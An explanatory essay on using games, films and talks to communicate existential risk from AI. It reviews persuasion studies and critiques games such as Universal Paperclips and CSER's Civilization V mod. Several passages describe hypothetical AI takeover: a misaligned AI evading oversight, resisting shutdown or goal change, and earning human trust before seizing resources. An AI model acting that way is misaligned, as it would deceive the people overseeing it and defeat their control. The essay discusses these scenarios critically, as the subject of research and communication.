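# Games and simulations as a way to communicate existential risk from AI

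## What interactive media are supposed to do, and how the claim can be tested

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news explainer, describes two broad ways this could happen. Someone could use a very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to develop a biological agent. Or people could lose control of the AI. A system whose goals differ from its makers' could copy itself, evade oversight, resist being shut down and attack the infrastructure everyone depends on. Many people who worry about this also fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build stronger AI before humans understand the result.

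Campaigners, researchers and policy institutes have tried to communicate existential risk from AI through interactive media: games, role-plays and simulations in which participants' actions change what happens next. Some are serious games, whose makers want to teach or persuade as well as entertain. Others are tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies or AI systems and make decisions in rounds while a facilitator runs the session.

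### Why the risk is hard to convey

The risk of an AI takeover is hard to communicate because nobody has lived through one and the steps that might lead to one are abstract. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) attribute this difficulty to three psychological barriers. People turn away from reminders of their own death and engage poorly with anything they cannot connect to their own lives. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic to them. Trippenbach and colleagues infer these barriers largely from psychological research on other subjects, and they conclude that campaigners should talk about lost jobs and harm to children instead. Game makers start from much the same difficulty but try to let people experience a takeover through play.

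Communicators also have no agreed estimate of the risk. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave their probability that future advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Prominent individuals disagree even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts P(doom), insiders' shorthand for the probability of such a catastrophe, at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero.

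Expert opinion does not settle how large the risk from AI is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts know AI systems well but have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks). Their answers also shift with the wording of the question. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but according to Axios, he also told CNN that anybody who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

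### What playing is meant to add

The strongest claim for interactive media is that playing a part in an AI catastrophe gives people an understanding, or a concern, that a film, a paper or a talk with the same content would not. CivAI, a non-profit that builds AI demonstrations, says that it makes interactive software "instead of research papers and abstract discussion", and calls the resulting evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". It wants players of its voice game, *We Need to Talk*, to feel the state of AI "at a gut level". On its page about the role-play *Intelligence Rising*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge promises possible futures that non-experts would probably not have thought of outside the exercise. The weaker claim that people enjoy games and learn something from them is far easier to support, but it doesn't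 justify building a game when a leaflet would be enough.

"Incontrovertible" is too strong. Firsthand contact can show a person what an AI model does today, but a game's designer decides what later models do in the game.

Four mechanisms could make the strong claim true, but they are not equally good reasons to prefer a game. The most distinctive is that players act and then see the consequences. A player who holds back a dangerous system, then watches a rival company release its own, experiences the argument about competitive pressure firsthand. This is called procedural rhetoric, which means arguing through a game's rules and their consequences instead of through words. A film or a paper cannot do this, so the strong claim depends mostly on this mechanism. It is also where a game can most easily mislead. A player who loses to the AI every time learns how the game works, but learns about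 the world only to the extent that the designer got the rules right.

Games also absorb people in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) calls this absorption "transportation" and describes it as a mixture of imagery, emotion and focused attention. In the paper's experiment with 97 people, those who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to the story's. *An Experimental Test of the Persuasive Effect of Source Similarity* lists several proposed reasons, one of which is that absorbed people argue back less. Less arguing back would help an inaccurate story persuade people as much as it would help an accurate one. Novels and films absorb people too, so transportation favours games only if playing absorbs people more deeply than reading or watching.

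Perspective-taking is another possibility, and the obvious one for role-plays. It means imagining another person's thoughts and feelings; *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* distinguishes it from empathic concern, which is feeling with or for that person. Most people presume that perspective-taking improves understanding. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking*. Participants asked to take another person's perspective tried harder and felt confident that they had succeeded, but they did not judge that person's mind more accurately. To do that, they needed information about the person. *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases* summarises those results and adds its own from a museum and a laboratory, where taking the perspective of American Indians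 increased emotion and empathy but did not reduce bias. A civil servant who plays the head of an AI company will therefore probably play the chief executive they already had in mind, unless the organisers supply facts about how such people decide. Organisers cannot do this for a player who takes the part of a future superhuman AI, because nobody has those facts.

Finally, a game might reduce psychological distance, which is how far off an event feels in time, place, likelihood and relation to oneself. A catastrophe that begins next spring, in the player's town and with the player's job, may feel nearer than "a risk to humanity this century". Whether it should feel nearer depends on how near it is, and experts disagree about that.

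### Why more concern is not yet more understanding

Researchers may use quite different measurements to say that a game "worked". Some test knowledge with questions that have right and wrong answers, such as what recursive self-improvement means. Others ask about concern, or how worried a person feels. Estimated probability is separate from concern, because someone can keep the same 5% estimate while becoming much more worried about it. Researchers may also measure support for policies, such as compulsory safety tests, or action, meaning what people later do with their time, money or vote.

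A game that succeeds on one of these outcomes may fail on another. *Gamified Disaster Education*, a 2026 review of games about natural hazards by Heidenreich, Kox and colleagues, describes two experiments by Çoban and Göktaş on earthquakes. In one, people who played a serious game gained more knowledge than people who had traditional lessons, but a practical drill was more effective than either. In the other, the game left people less motivated to prepare for an earthquake than traditional teaching did. Of the 42 publications the review found that measured effects on players, only one reported actual behaviour, which was that participants formed a community flood partnership after a game about local flooding. Heidenreich and colleagues also complain that some researchers confuse knowledge of a risk with awareness or perception of it.

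Mistaking a change in opinion for better understanding is a particular problem with AI, because nobody knows the true risk. Suppose a game raises a player's estimate of existential risk from 10% to 30%. The player has moved closer to the truth if the true risk is 50% but has been misled if it is 2%, and a survey would show the same rise of 20 percentage points in both cases. Likewise, greater concern reflects better understanding only if the player was not concerned enough before.

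Vividness makes the problem worse, because the most compelling story may not be the best supported. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* compares narratives about AI harms. The most compelling one, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports.

Researchers can test players' understanding with specific questions that have better and worse answers, whatever the true probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. After a game, they can ask players what current AI systems can and cannot do. They can also ask players to give the argument that people might lose control of AI, and the best reply to it.

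### Compared with what?

An invented example shows how much a game's apparent effect depends on what it is compared with. Organisers randomly assign 300 volunteers to three groups of 100. Everyone rates their concern about an AI catastrophe from 0 to 10, and again an hour later. In between, one group plays a game, one reads a leaflet with the same facts and story, and one does nothing in particular.

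| What the group did | Average before | Average after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played the game | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Nothing | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Read the leaflet | 5.0 | 5.9 | 0.9 |

Organisers who survey only the players are running a before-and-after study, and they see a rise of 1.0. If they add the group that did nothing, they find that 0.3 of this would have happened anyway, perhaps because the opening questions set people thinking, which leaves 0.7 for the game. The leaflet readers are an informative control, a comparison group that gets the same content in another medium. The players' rise is 0.1 larger than theirs.

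Because studies use different scales, researchers convert such differences into an effect size. They divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average:

effect size = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ SD

In a before-and-after study, the two averages come from the same group at different times. If the SD here is 2 points, the game's effect is 1.0 ÷ 2 = 0.5 SD in the before-and-after study, 0.7 ÷ 2 = 0.35 SD against no treatment, and 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05 SD against the leaflet. By a common rule of thumb, which treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, the same hour of play has anything from a medium effect to practically none, depending on the comparison.

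The 0.1-point difference between the game and the leaflet is not evidence of an advantage, because with 100 people in each group, chance alone can easily put two averages half a point apart. It does not prove that the two are equal either, since the same data are compatible with a true lead of 0.6 points (0.3 SD). Experimenters also make sure that people read the leaflet, whereas outside the experiment a game may reach people who would have thrown the leaflet away.

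*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of teaching 605 people about bias and fairness in AI, though not about catastrophic risk. Some used an interactive web tutorial in which they could change settings, such as the make-up of a dataset, and watch the AI's behaviour change. Others read the same explanations as a PDF, and the rest got no teaching. On the topic of how datasets carry their makers' assumptions, average scores rose from 0.53 to 0.67 with the interactive tutorial, but they also rose from 0.46 to 0.58 with no tutorial. Across all topics, after adjusting for starting scores, the PDF readers finished 0.01 behind the interactive group and the untaught group 0.04 behind. Neither gap was statistically significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy", a conclusion based on the before-and-after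 gains. The interactive group did beat the untaught group on questions about topics outside its tutorial, but its lead over the PDF readers on those questions was small enough to be chance.

Other studies with informative controls have also found no clear advantage for games. *Measuring Effectiveness of Persuasive Games Using an Informative Control Condition* compared EnerCities, a game about energy, with a document that held nearly the same information, and found no significant difference in attitudes or knowledge. Heidenreich and colleagues report that players of a disaster game in New Zealand became more confident of their ability to cope, but no more so than people who read a leaflet.

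A game, or at least something close to one, can pass this test, though. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system in which people and an AI write a personal story together about a future crisis. In two experiments, the system made the risk feel closer by 0.80 and 0.90 SD compared with writing about something unrelated. The effect was less than half as large when compared with a short scenario by an expert (0.36 and 0.38 SD), but this smaller effect is the kind of evidence that the strong claim needs, if only for how close the risk feels.

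Even a study with a good comparison can fail to detect a game's effect if players' answers were already near the top of the scale. Players who start with a concern of 9.5 out of 10 can rise by half a point at most, however deeply the game affects them. This problem, called a ceiling effect, is a real danger in studies of AI games, since people who choose to spend an evening playing through an AI catastrophe are likely to be worried already.

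A demand effect, in which people change their answers because they guess what the researchers hope to hear, pushes the other way. A player who has just watched an AI destroy the world, and is then asked the same question about AI risk for the second time in an hour, can easily see which answer would please the organisers. Comparing players with a group that did nothing does not remove the problem, because that group has had no such hint. Leaflet readers have had much the same hint, which is another reason to prefer an informative control. Asking again weeks later also helps, because by then the wish to please has faded and only a lasting change would still show. Of the 42 publications on natural-hazard games that measured effects, Heidenreich and colleagues counted 34 with a before-and-after design, eight with a control group and five with a later follow-up.

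## How far talks, films and texts move beliefs about AI risk

Building a game takes far more work than giving a talk, so game makers need to know what a talk, article or film already achieves. Researchers have measured this several times for AI risk, though mostly with before-and-after studies.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University on the danger of superhuman AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. One counterargument was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing and so may grasp human values better than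 other kinds of AI would. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The main question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment, came from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

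They could match both answers for 89 people. The average estimate in this group rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
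| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all.)

Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew little. Afterwards, the experts' estimates were lower than the newcomers'. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, but perhaps they had heard Soares's case before and so found nothing new in it. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, so this is weak evidence. Still, if the experts were the better judges, the rise among newcomers may not reflect better understanding, because it moved their estimates further from the experts'.

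Newcomers also became more confident in their own estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares interpret the extra confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but it could equally be the effect of an hour with a fluent speaker.

The study has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 6.4 points Soares and Kestin's conversation produced. Kestin and Soares calculate that the observed mix of increases and decreases is 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move up at the observed rate as if both directions were equally likely. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation doesn't rule out a demand effect, which would also push answers up. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the audience may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. One of the two researchers was also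 the speaker whose argument was being tested, and he had a book to defend.

The audience was unusual too. Its average estimate at the start was about 50%, while the median AI researcher in 2023 gave 5% in answer to a similar question. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. That figure could rise by at most seven points, and it rose to 96%. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been the ones who liked the event least.

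The wide answer ranges add some noise. Somebody who went from 59% to 61% counts as having moved 20 points, while somebody who went from 41% to 59% counts as not having moved. If all 35 people who changed their answer had moved up by the width of one middle range, the average would have risen by about 5 points, which is close to the published figure. So most people didn't change their answer after the evening, and about a third moved up the scale, typically by one step.

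### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more public awareness of such risks, ran an earlier test with much shorter material. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes ten online surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch adults. Everyone in a survey saw the same item, one of three videos or seven articles. Before and after seeing it, participants listed and ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, and gave a percentage chance that AI would do so. Across all 500 people, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

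Otto also reports that "awareness" increased in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. This figure is less useful than it looks because the researchers counted a participant as more aware if AI rose in the ranking or appeared in it for the first time, but counted a fall as no effect. Even if people's answers had changed at random, this method would have recorded an increase in awareness. The percentage estimates do not have this problem, because rises and falls can cancel out in an average.

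Videos raised the estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, but the videos and articles differed in much more than their medium, so the gap may not show that richer media, such as games, are more persuasive. A CNN video featuring Stephen Hawking did especially well, and one reader of the summary attributed this to Hawking's reputation. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, whom Kraus thought an excellent speaker. Comparing a good game with a dull leaflet would also fail to isolate the effect of the medium, even if both contained the same facts.

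These surveys had no comparison group either, and participants could easily guess their purpose, because they named possible causes of extinction, watched or read a warning about AI, and then named the causes again. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and its users are more educated and more left-leaning than the public. The researchers did not check how long the effect lasted. Otto cites previous research in which about half of such effects persisted, which would leave a lasting rise of 3 or 4 points.

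Asking people whether a text changed their views is a cruder method, and it produces more impressive numbers. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, had 100 people read one of four short texts, then asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. After about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned. But he didn't ask how concerned they were beforehand, twenty of them were his friends and family, and people asked directly whether a text affected them are inclined to say it did. A story about humans gradually losing control of AI scored higher than an explanation of why AI might pursue its goals too literally. The differences among the four texts were small enough to be chance, so they don't show that stories work better than arguments.

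Better evidence comes from a side arm of an experiment on human-like descriptions of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some participants to read three articles about AI's dangers and others to read neutral explainers. The 97 people who read the warnings lowered their rating of AI's effect on society by 0.4 on a five-point scale, while readers of the explainers raised theirs by about 0.1, so the warnings made a difference of half a point. The warnings also reduced trust in safety testing. Their readers barely changed their views on whether humans could lose control of AI, the topic closest to existential risk. The warnings may still have had an effect there, since the questions on that topic changed between the two surveys and agreement fell clearly among readers of the explainers.

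### Why a persuasive message may not mobilise anyone

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that telling people about extinction was not the best way to get them to act on AI, despite what the evidence above might suggest. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They then had 1,063 Americans judge how strongly each message would move them to do something about AI, for example sign a petition or write to their representative.

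Their method was maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A message scored higher the more often people picked it as most compelling and the less often they picked it as least compelling. Having to choose stops people from calling everything very important, as they can on a rating scale. Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

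The result does not contradict the Harvard study, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether a message changed anyone's estimate of the risk. Their forced choice shows only which message people prefer. Someone who left the Harvard study with an estimate of 70% instead of 50% might find a warning about extinction entirely convincing and still choose the one about jobs. Kestin and Soares measured beliefs and priorities, but not whether anyone in the audience took action afterwards.

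People may already be concerned about AI risk without treating it as a priority. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But when their own survey asked people in five countries to name important problems, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Making a few more people concerned would do little to close that gap. A game maker who wants players to write to a politician should therefore measure whether they write, rather than assume that they will if they come to think the risk is higher.

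The message test also has limitations. Trippenbach and colleagues showed single sentences to people who had not sought out the subject, whereas the Harvard audience had chosen to spend an hour on it. Extinction is hard to make plausible in one sentence, while everybody knows what it means to lose a job. Each theme's score also depended on only three sentences, and one badly received sentence, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the score for mental health. Finally, respondents said what would move them to act, but they might not actually do so.

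Other critics of extinction messages worry that they distract people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. People who saw accounts of existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the result, notes that it doesn't show whether such stories divert funding and regulators' attention.

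### What films have done

Films are the non-interactive medium most like story games, since they show a catastrophe happening to particular people. Campaigners often point to *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that raised the importance of an issue and mobilised the public, and they cite a 1989 study by Schofield and Pavelchak of its impact on attitudes to nuclear war.

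The film's success is a problem for their argument, because nuclear war is also an existential threat that most viewers had never experienced. They reply that it was not really abstract in 1983, because viewers knew pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. There are no comparable images or memories of an AI takeover. The reply is reasonable, but it is an explanation after the fact, and the public had also been debating nuclear weapons for decades. A film about AI could fail because viewers lack such memories or because there has been no such debate, and one successful film about nuclear war is not enough to show which mattered.

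Measuring only concern can miss how a film changes other beliefs about a risk. In the Hollywood disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), the climate collapses within days. In a study published in 2006, Lowe and colleagues found that viewers came away more concerned about climate change, but thought abrupt climate change less likely and further off than before. The researchers' explanation was that viewers recognised the film as science fiction and disbelieved it.

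The viewers' disbelief was partly justified, since the collapse in the film is far faster than anything climate scientists expect. But they seem to have extended it to abrupt climate change in general, which scientists take seriously. If the researchers had asked viewers only how concerned they were, the film would have looked like a success. A game in which an AI kills everyone in an afternoon could backfire in the same way, leaving players shaken but more confident that such things happen only in games. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly complain that films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator* make an AI takeover seem as fictional as superhero villains.

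The most prominent film about AI risk so far is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, interviews more than 40 experts, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, about the world his child will grow up in. In *The AI Doc Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, Silverstein (2026) describes a tug-of-war between dread and an almost utopian optimism. It is therefore unclear whether the film would make viewers more or less worried about AI, or by how much.

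Tristan Harris, a campaigner who appears in *The AI Doc*, said that he wanted it to be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth'" for AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* quotes this remark and accuses the film of absorbing panic instead of investigating it. When the film reached Netflix in September, the Center for Humane Technology announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it, but that figure counts potential viewers. The closest figure to a count of people who took action is the 6,948 sign-ups on the film's website by early April, reported on Slashdot, a technology news site.

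Nobody appears to have published a study of how the film affected its viewers' beliefs. Opinion polls can't isolate the film's effect, because too much else has happened since its release. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview with Roher and Harris, opens by noting that a series of AI-driven hacks and other incidents has caused further alarm since the film came out. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning people to watch this documentary or one on another subject, and surveying them before, immediately after and some weeks later.

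### How large a shift, and in whom

The two studies that asked for a probability found similar increases. The average estimate rose by 6.4 percentage points after an hour-long talk at Harvard, and by 6.8 after a single article or video in the Observatory's study. The similarity is partly an accident, because the starting estimates were very different. The Observatory's participants increased their estimate by half, and the Harvard audience by only an eighth. Both figures probably overstate the effect of the talk, article or video itself, because they include any demand effect and any effect of asking the question more than once.

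A game whose players raise their estimates by 7 points has therefore not been shown to do better than a newspaper article. Showing that it does would take a large study. Suppose that a game raises estimates by 10 points and a video with the same content raises them by 7, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented but plausible figure). Researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and with 50 in each group they would usually miss it.

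Some groups also moved more than others. At Harvard, the rise was 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. In the Observatory's surveys, women moved 4.3 points more than men, and people with a bachelor's degree moved more than people with other levels of education.

AI experts' beliefs appear to move very little. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned AI researchers and engineers to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or a neutral magazine article about AI. The warnings ranged from a sober excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Experts became slightly more concerned afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario had much the same effect as the neutral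 article. One participant objected that their assigned text would "extrapolate naively from a graph". Only 87 people continued past the reading, roughly 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that reading a text has close to no effect on experts, so a role-play that moved a group of them by even a few points, when a text on the same scenario did not, would be a worthwhile result.

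## Universal Paperclips and other games that put the player in charge of an AI

Unlike a talk, an article or a film, a game can make an argument through its rules, which reward some moves, punish others and make the rest impossible. Players learn the argument by trying things. The game designer and scholar Ian Bogost proposed the term "procedural rhetoric" for this in *The Rhetoric of Video Games* (2008).

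Bogost's own game *Take Back Illinois* shows how this works. The Republicans in the Illinois House of Representatives commissioned it in 2004 to explain their election platform. In the part about medical malpractice, sick citizens infect their neighbours, and the player sends the sick to doctors. If courts can award large sums for non-economic harm, such as pain, doctors' insurance stays expensive and doctors start to leave the state, so nobody is left to treat the sick. Bogost says that a player cannot win without lowering the maximum award. Anyone who plays for ten minutes will understand what the Republicans believed about malpractice lawsuits, but playing the game cannot show whether lower awards really keep doctors in Illinois.

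Games about AI have the same limitation, and it matters more for them because there has been no AI catastrophe to check their rules against.

### Universal Paperclips: the player as the AI

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an imaginary superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake in designing its goal. The AI doesn't hate anyone, but it resists attempts to change its goal because a new goal would mean fewer paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

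The thought experiment depends on two claims. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* states as "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". If that is right, an AI would not stop making paperclips merely because it became intelligent enough to see that they are pointless. The second is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that almost any final goal gives an AI reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as protecting itself and becoming more intelligent.

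Frank Lantz, a professor of game studies, turned the thought experiment into *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game he released in October 2017. It consists almost entirely of plain text, buttons and numbers. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) and the essay *2017: Universal Paperclips* describe how the game unfolds.

In Universal Paperclips, the player starts with a counter at zero and a button that makes one paperclip per click. Each clip uses an inch of wire, so the player has to set a price and sell clips to buy more wire. After a hundred clicks, the player can buy machines that make clips automatically. Up to this point, the game could be about running a lemonade stand, and the player has seen nothing on the screen that identifies them as an AI.

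At 2,000 clips the game displays the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled". The player can now add computing power, but only as far as humans trust the AI. Helping people earns trust. Curing male baldness earns 20 points and achieving world peace earns 12, and the player wants both because trust allows more processors.

Human customers are now the main obstacle, since the player can't buy wire without selling clips. Advertising helps a little. Then the player develops HypnoDrones and releases them with a single click. All of Earth's resources become available for making clips, and customers no longer matter. Schmalzer points out that the screen only displays what is useful for making paperclips, so the player never finds out what happened to the humans.

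In the second stage, drones gather matter and turn it into wire until the Earth is used up. In the third, the player launches probes that copy themselves and spread through the universe. Probes work better with more independence, but some of the independent ones turn against the mission, a problem called "value drift" in the game, and the player must fight billions of them. The AI escaped its makers' control, and now it loses control of some of its own copies. At the end, the player dismantles the probes, the factories and finally the AI's own memory to make the last clips, bringing the total to 30 septendecillion, a three followed by 55 zeros.

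Lantz's rules make both of Bostrom's claims true in the game. The AI grows far more intelligent, but the player can never use that intelligence to question whether paperclips are worth making. Self-improvement and the takeover are the quickest ways to make more clips. The rules also imply that an AI's good behaviour proves little, because the player cures diseases right up until releasing the drones. The game is a strong example of procedural rhetoric, since a player who ends all wars to get more processors has acted out the argument before anyone explains it.

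The rules leave out two of the steps that people argue about most: how an AI would come to have such a goal, and how it would take over. The game begins after the programmers' mistake. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes the drones as using a "never-revealed, but extremely potent method". No human notices the plan in time, and no other AI stands in the way. Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, defended the lack of a long war in an interview with Wired by saying that a smart AI would not strike before it was ready. He may be right, but clicking a button labelled HypnoDrones teaches a player nothing about whether a real AI could get that far.

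The premise about goals is also open to dispute. Yudkowsky describes a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in which a strange goal makes an intelligent agent no harder to create, except to the extent that the goal itself is hard to compute. *No strong orthogonality from selection pressure* grants that a paperclip maximiser may be possible in principle, but argues against the strong form. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun accepts the premise but questions the ending, because he suspects that a world devoted to paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". Players can't explore either idea, because Lantz has settled both questions in advance.

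Lantz thinks that players learn firsthand how it feels to be "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". Intelligent adults do stay up late to make a number rise, and having done so may make the orthogonality thesis easier to imagine. But the experience is not evidence for the thesis, because players know that nobody gets hurt and would presumably stop if the drones were real.

### The Civilization V mod: the player as a state

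In *Civilization V*, a popular strategy game, each player leads a nation from ancient times into the space age. In January 2018 CSER released *Superintelligence*, a free modification, or mod, for the game. The researcher Shahar Avin managed the project, and the developer Shai Shapira made the mod. A nation can normally win through science by sending a spaceship to Alpha Centauri, but in the mod it has to complete a programme of AI research instead.

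Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, a player's review, explains the mod's main rules. AI research centres produce the points a nation needs to win. Every centre in the world also raises a shared risk counter, and when the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence takes over and everybody loses. Safety centres slow the counter, but players can start AI research long before they can build safety centres. Military AI strengthens a nation's forces and adds a lot of risk.

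These rules are meant to give every nation an incentive to build too many research centres. A nation that builds one keeps all the research, while the whole world shares the danger, and the competition is winner-takes-all. The reviewer never had to face this dilemma. They chose a fairly easy difficulty setting, got far ahead of the other nations, ignored military AI and waited until safety centres became available.

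The mod's treatment of uncertainty is worse. Players can see exactly how close the world is to disaster, but nobody knows when, or whether, real AI would become uncontrollable. The reviewer considers that uncertainty the best reason to start safety work early, but admits that a long game that ended without warning would not be much fun. The mod also does little to explain why a superintelligence would be dangerous. The explanations are in the game's built-in encyclopedia, which the reviewer discovered only after finishing.

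Mike Cook, who built a game-designing AI called Angelina, objected that the takeover "will always happen unless players avert it" (quoted in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics*, a 2018 discussion on MetaFilter). Cook argued that a hobbyist could make such a rule without much harm, but that Cambridge's name gives it academic authority. He also noticed that the remedy, building safety labs, resembles CSER's own work, and he thought the mod felt like "a branding activity for the lab".

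Avin was aware that the mod could spread fear, but he told MIT Technology Review that players also see the range of tools they have for reducing the risk. By the magazine's account, though, only safety research reduces it. Safety research always works in the mod. A nation that pays for a safety centre slows the risk counter, whereas a real government could fund years of research and find nothing useful. Players may therefore come away too frightened of the default outcome and too confident that safety research will prevent it.

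### The Choice Before Us: the player as a company

The newest of the three games, *The Choice Before Us*, came out of a contest called Keep the Future Human. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, ran the contest to promote the ideas in an essay of the same name. In *A browser game about AI safety*, the game's maker, Nick, writes that "sometimes a game gets through where an essay wouldn't" and hopes that people will share the game with friends and family who have heard of AI alignment (making AI systems do what people actually want) but do not see why it matters.

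The player runs a small AI lab. A rival lab soon appears and steals the player's resources if the player builds too slowly. If the player builds too fast without working on alignment, everyone loses. Later the player can support or oppose a safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down, but by then the world depends on the player's inventions in medicine, materials and climate technology, so the pressure continues. The player wins by building "Tool AI", systems of limited scope that help people without replacing them. As the player's AI becomes more powerful, the game's buttons and menus may start to misbehave. Nick intends this as a taste of what a misaligned AI would feel like.

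This game includes much more of the politics than the Cambridge mod does, but its rules settle the hardest political questions in favour of the contest's position. Regulators tend to catch the lab that cheats, and limited tools are enough to win. In reality, a company could hide what it is training, and customers might prefer a more general system that needs less supervision. A player who wins has learned what the contest's organisers recommend, much as a player of *Take Back Illinois* learned what the Republicans recommended.

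Nick openly says of the game, "It's not a simulation and I made tradeoffs for fun." Nick also tried to stay faithful to "the spirit of reality", but the post doesn't list the trade-offs, so players can't tell which rules are claims about AI and which just keep the game moving. For instance, Nick calls the game optimistic overall, and players might reasonably wonder whether that optimism is a forecast. Few people want to play a game they can't win, so even a designer who thought humanity's chances were very poor would have a reason to include a happy ending.

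### Does a game that decrees disaster beg the question?

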